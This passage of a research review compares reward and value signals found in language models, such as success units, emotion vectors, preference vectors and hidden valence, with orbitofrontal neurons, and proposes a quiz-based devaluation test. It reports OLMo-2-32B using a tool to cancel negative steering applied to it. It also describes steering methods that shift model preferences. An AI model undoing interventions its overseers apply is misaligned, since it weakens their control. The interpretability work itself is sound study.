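To measure surprise, Xu and colleagues stopped the model after each paragraph of an answer and had it finish the problem many times from there. If three in ten attempts succeeded before a paragraph and eight in ten after it, that paragraph's prediction error was +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors, and again a small share of the units was enough to do so. Xu and colleagues call these units "dopamine neurons", by analogy with the brain.

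In the plotted examples, unit 1517 in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a crucial step and dips when it makes a mistake. It therefore responds to both positive and negative surprises, unlike the OFC's non-reward neurons. The overall relation is weaker than these examples suggest. In one model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 across layers, even after excluding every paragraph with an error of 0.3 or less.

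Still, three models solved 72.3% of problems on average when the probe picked the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) had already reported such signals in Llama 3 70B as it learned reward tasks from examples in its prompt.

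### Removing the success units

Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of the units that predict success to zero in layer 2 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to test whether the model depends on them.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
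| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Removing the same number of random units left MATH500 accuracy at 77.0%. Removing units chosen by a probe trained to predict the next token did no harm either, so the effect does not occur with every trained probe.

Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary. They warn that a probe trained on different answers might select different units, and that the selected units may overlap with units that have unusually large activations, which could be important for other reasons. In layer 2, removing several known kinds of large or influential unit did much less damage than removing the success units. But in layer 3, removing units chosen by a standard measure of importance, with no reference to reward, cut accuracy to 48.2%.

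Errors that accumulate over many steps could also explain, more simply, why the damage affected reasoning more than recall. If the damage added a 1% chance of an answer-ruining error at each step, a 50-step solution would avoid such errors only about 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a one-step answer. Xu and colleagues tested recall only after removing units in layer 2. Removing units in layer 5 left MATH500 accuracy at 1.2%, which looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of a value signal.

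Setting a unit to zero resembles a suction lesion more than an excitotoxic one, because it erases all the information that earlier layers have added to it, including information that later layers use for other purposes. The behavioural result also differs from the narrow devaluation deficit in monkeys without areas 11 and 13. Xu and colleagues measured whether the model could solve problems, not what it chose.

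### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did measure choices. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each with a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the model's hidden states over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed patterns common in neutral text. This left one direction in the hidden state, or *vector*, for each emotion.

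The emotion vectors respond to meaning as well as wording. For example, when a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changed which vectors were active.

The researchers then asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting spreadsheets 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The ratings correlated positively with how strongly an activity activated the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71) and negatively with how strongly it activated the "hostile" vector (r = −0.74).

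Those correlations could arise just because training had taught Claude to refuse hostile tasks. So Sofroniew and colleagues *steered* Claude by adding an emotion vector to its hidden state while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would then win about 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, vectors that correlated more strongly with preference also changed it more (r = 0.85).

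This is good evidence that the vectors can influence stated preferences. It does not show that the activity is a reward for Claude, because steering may change how the model interprets the activity, much as the cheese label changed how people interpreted an odour.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that these "functional emotions" do not imply subjective experience. The model learned about emotions from human writing, where predicting what people will do next requires knowing how they feel. The vectors represent the concept of an emotion, regardless of who has it, and do not by themselves track the emotional state of Claude or anyone else. The researchers also found no evidence of an emotional state held in persistent activity, which Rolls's account of goal-directed action would lead one to look for.

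### Value without a change in content

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied choices instead of stories. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of thousands, and calculated from these choices how much each model favoured each task. They then found a direction in each model's hidden state that predicted these preferences, including for tasks not used to find it (r = 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen).

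To check that this *preference vector* reflected more than the content of the task, the researchers kept the task the same and changed the prompt. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised the scores of tasks about cheese, and changes in score closely followed changes in choice (r ≈ 0.95). When Gemma played an evil character, harmful answers scored higher than harmless ones, reversing the usual order. This full reversal appeared in only one of the two models, and only when the researchers read the signal at the end of the model's answer.

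In Gemma, adding the vector to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the chance of choosing the first task between about 1% and 99%, depending on which task it was added to. The same method produced no comparable effect in Qwen. The vector's causal role in choice may therefore depend on the model, or on where and how researchers intervene.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, removed the influence of wording. A model wrote several passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers ran the same text through the model again, adding a vector for good or bad feeling only while it processed the passages about one zone. They then stopped adding the vector and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The text was unchanged, but the model still had access to stored results from its earlier processing.

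In five of seven models, positive steering made the zone more likely to win and negative steering made it less likely. Most models could still repeat the passages accurately, so steering had changed the zone's value but left the model's record of the zone's contents intact. This closely parallels the separation of value from identity in the OFC.

However, in the three models that Berg and Kaiser tested, steering passages about a visitor named Maya changed a model's choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits. The steering seems to have made the zone good or bad for anyone, not specifically for the model.

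One model, OLMo-2-32B, also had a tool that cancelled steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with about 7% under steering in a random direction. Negative steering therefore comes close to meeting Rolls's definition of a punisher. Positive steering did not clearly act as a reward. The model applied it in 13.5% of conversations after experiencing it and in 10% without having experienced it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model could also read the gloomy text it had produced under negative steering, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the hidden signal.

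Berg and Kaiser found almost no effect of hidden valence on choice in a version of OLMo-2-32B that had learned only to predict text. Most of the effect appeared during *preference optimisation*, a later stage that trains a model to favour some answers over others. The model already had a direction for good and bad feeling before this stage, and the training seems to have linked that direction to choice.

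### Is predicted correctness value to the model?

A model could predict that its answer is right without the answer having any value to it, just as a weather forecaster can predict rain without wanting it. When training rewards right answers, predicted correctness is value in the reinforcement learning sense. But many of the success units predate such training. Xu and colleagues compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, and the overlap they report implies that about 44% of the top 1% of units were the same in both versions. Reinforcement learning cannot have created those units, although it may have changed how the model uses them.

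In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a related signal in Qwen3-8B. They used conversations in which a player had to discover a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash", and compared the model's activity just before and just after the text satisfied the rule. The resulting direction was more active when the model said its maths answers were right, and steering against it made the model stop and reconsider more often.

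Jiang and colleagues then trained copies of the model to pick one particular word from a list. The signal became stronger when the model used that word, even in unrelated sentences. But strengthening the signal for a word on the list did not make the model pick it more often. They conclude that the signal reflects the model's confidence in its own course, not the word's desirability. Offer-value cells in the OFC, by contrast, also encode the value of options that the monkey rejects.

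Other results link models' representations of success more closely to good and bad. In *How's it going*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained models in a maze of emoji, where they rewarded reaching a ruler and punished reaching a card index. The direction in the models' activations that separated rewarded from punished moves aligned with the one that separated positive from negative emotion concepts. The effects remained when the researchers swapped the emoji, so they came from the reward rather than the pictures. The same direction was also more active for correct answers to maths and general-knowledge questions than for wrong ones, even when the model was equally confident in both.

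This overlap is suggestive, but models also learn from human writing, in which success, praise and happiness often go together. A signal could therefore track all three even if the model had no stake in the outcome. Gilg and colleagues did separate truth from preference. Their preference vector normally scored true statements above false ones, but the order reversed when Gemma played a compulsive liar, which would not have happened if the vector tracked only truth.

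### Scoring the signals against the brain

The table compares each signal against five properties of OFC neurons. "Untested" means the experiment described above did not test the property, and "absent" means the signal lacked it.

| Signal | Value separate from identity | Change after devaluation | Fast reversal | Specific rewards kept distinct | Causal role in choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque OFC | shown | shown | shown | shown | shown |
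| Success units (Xu and colleagues) | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Value axis (Jiang and colleagues) | shown | untested | untested | absent | absent |
| Maze reward (Han and colleagues) | shown | untested | untested | absent | untested |
| Emotion vectors (Sofroniew and colleagues) | untested | untested | untested | untested | shown |
| Preference vector (Gilg and colleagues) | shown | untested | untested | absent | shown in Gemma, absent in Qwen |
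| Hidden valence (Berg and Kaiser) | shown in five of seven models | untested | untested | absent | shown in five of seven models |

Four signals score "absent" for specific rewards because the researchers looked for a single direction running from bad to good. This direction works like a common currency, and the models may still represent particular rewards elsewhere. The 171 emotion vectors distinguish between emotions, not between rewards.

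The cheese experiment comes closest to devaluation, since "you hate cheese" specifically lowered the score of cheese tasks. But the prompt specified what to dislike, whereas a monkey that has eaten its fill of peanuts must work out which object to avoid. As for reversal, language models can switch their choices after one error, but the experiment that showed this did not track any of these signals.

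### A devaluation test

Researchers could test whether a success signal represents value, rather than just correctness, by changing what a correct answer is worth. Suppose a model takes a quiz with maths and geography questions, and only the first five correct answers in each subject earn a point. After five correct maths answers, another earns nothing, while correct geography answers still earn points. The prompt would state the rule at the start but not say when maths answers stopped earning points.

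The researchers would then insert a correct answer into the model's reply and record the signal as the model processed it. Without this step, a model that stopped trying at maths would make more mistakes, which alone would lower its predicted correctness. In a further condition, the researchers would ask for wrong answers in the quiz.

| Correct answer inserted | If the signal is correctness | If it is success at the task | If it is value |
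|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, points still available | high | high | high |
| Maths, limit reached | high | high | low |
| Geography, points still available | high | high | high |
| Maths, when the quiz asks for wrong answers | high | low | low |

The researchers would repeat the test with geography reaching its limit first. They would also let the model choose its next subject without telling it the score. If the signal guides choice, weakening it should make the model less likely to switch to geography but leave its accuracy in both subjects unchanged. That result would match the effect of losing areas 11 and 13 much better than a collapse in maths does.

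A signal that passed could still represent what points are worth to quiz players in general. To check, the researchers could add a second player, Maya, who has reached her maths limit while the model has not. If the signal for the model's own maths answers still fell, it would be tracking value in the story rather than value to the model.
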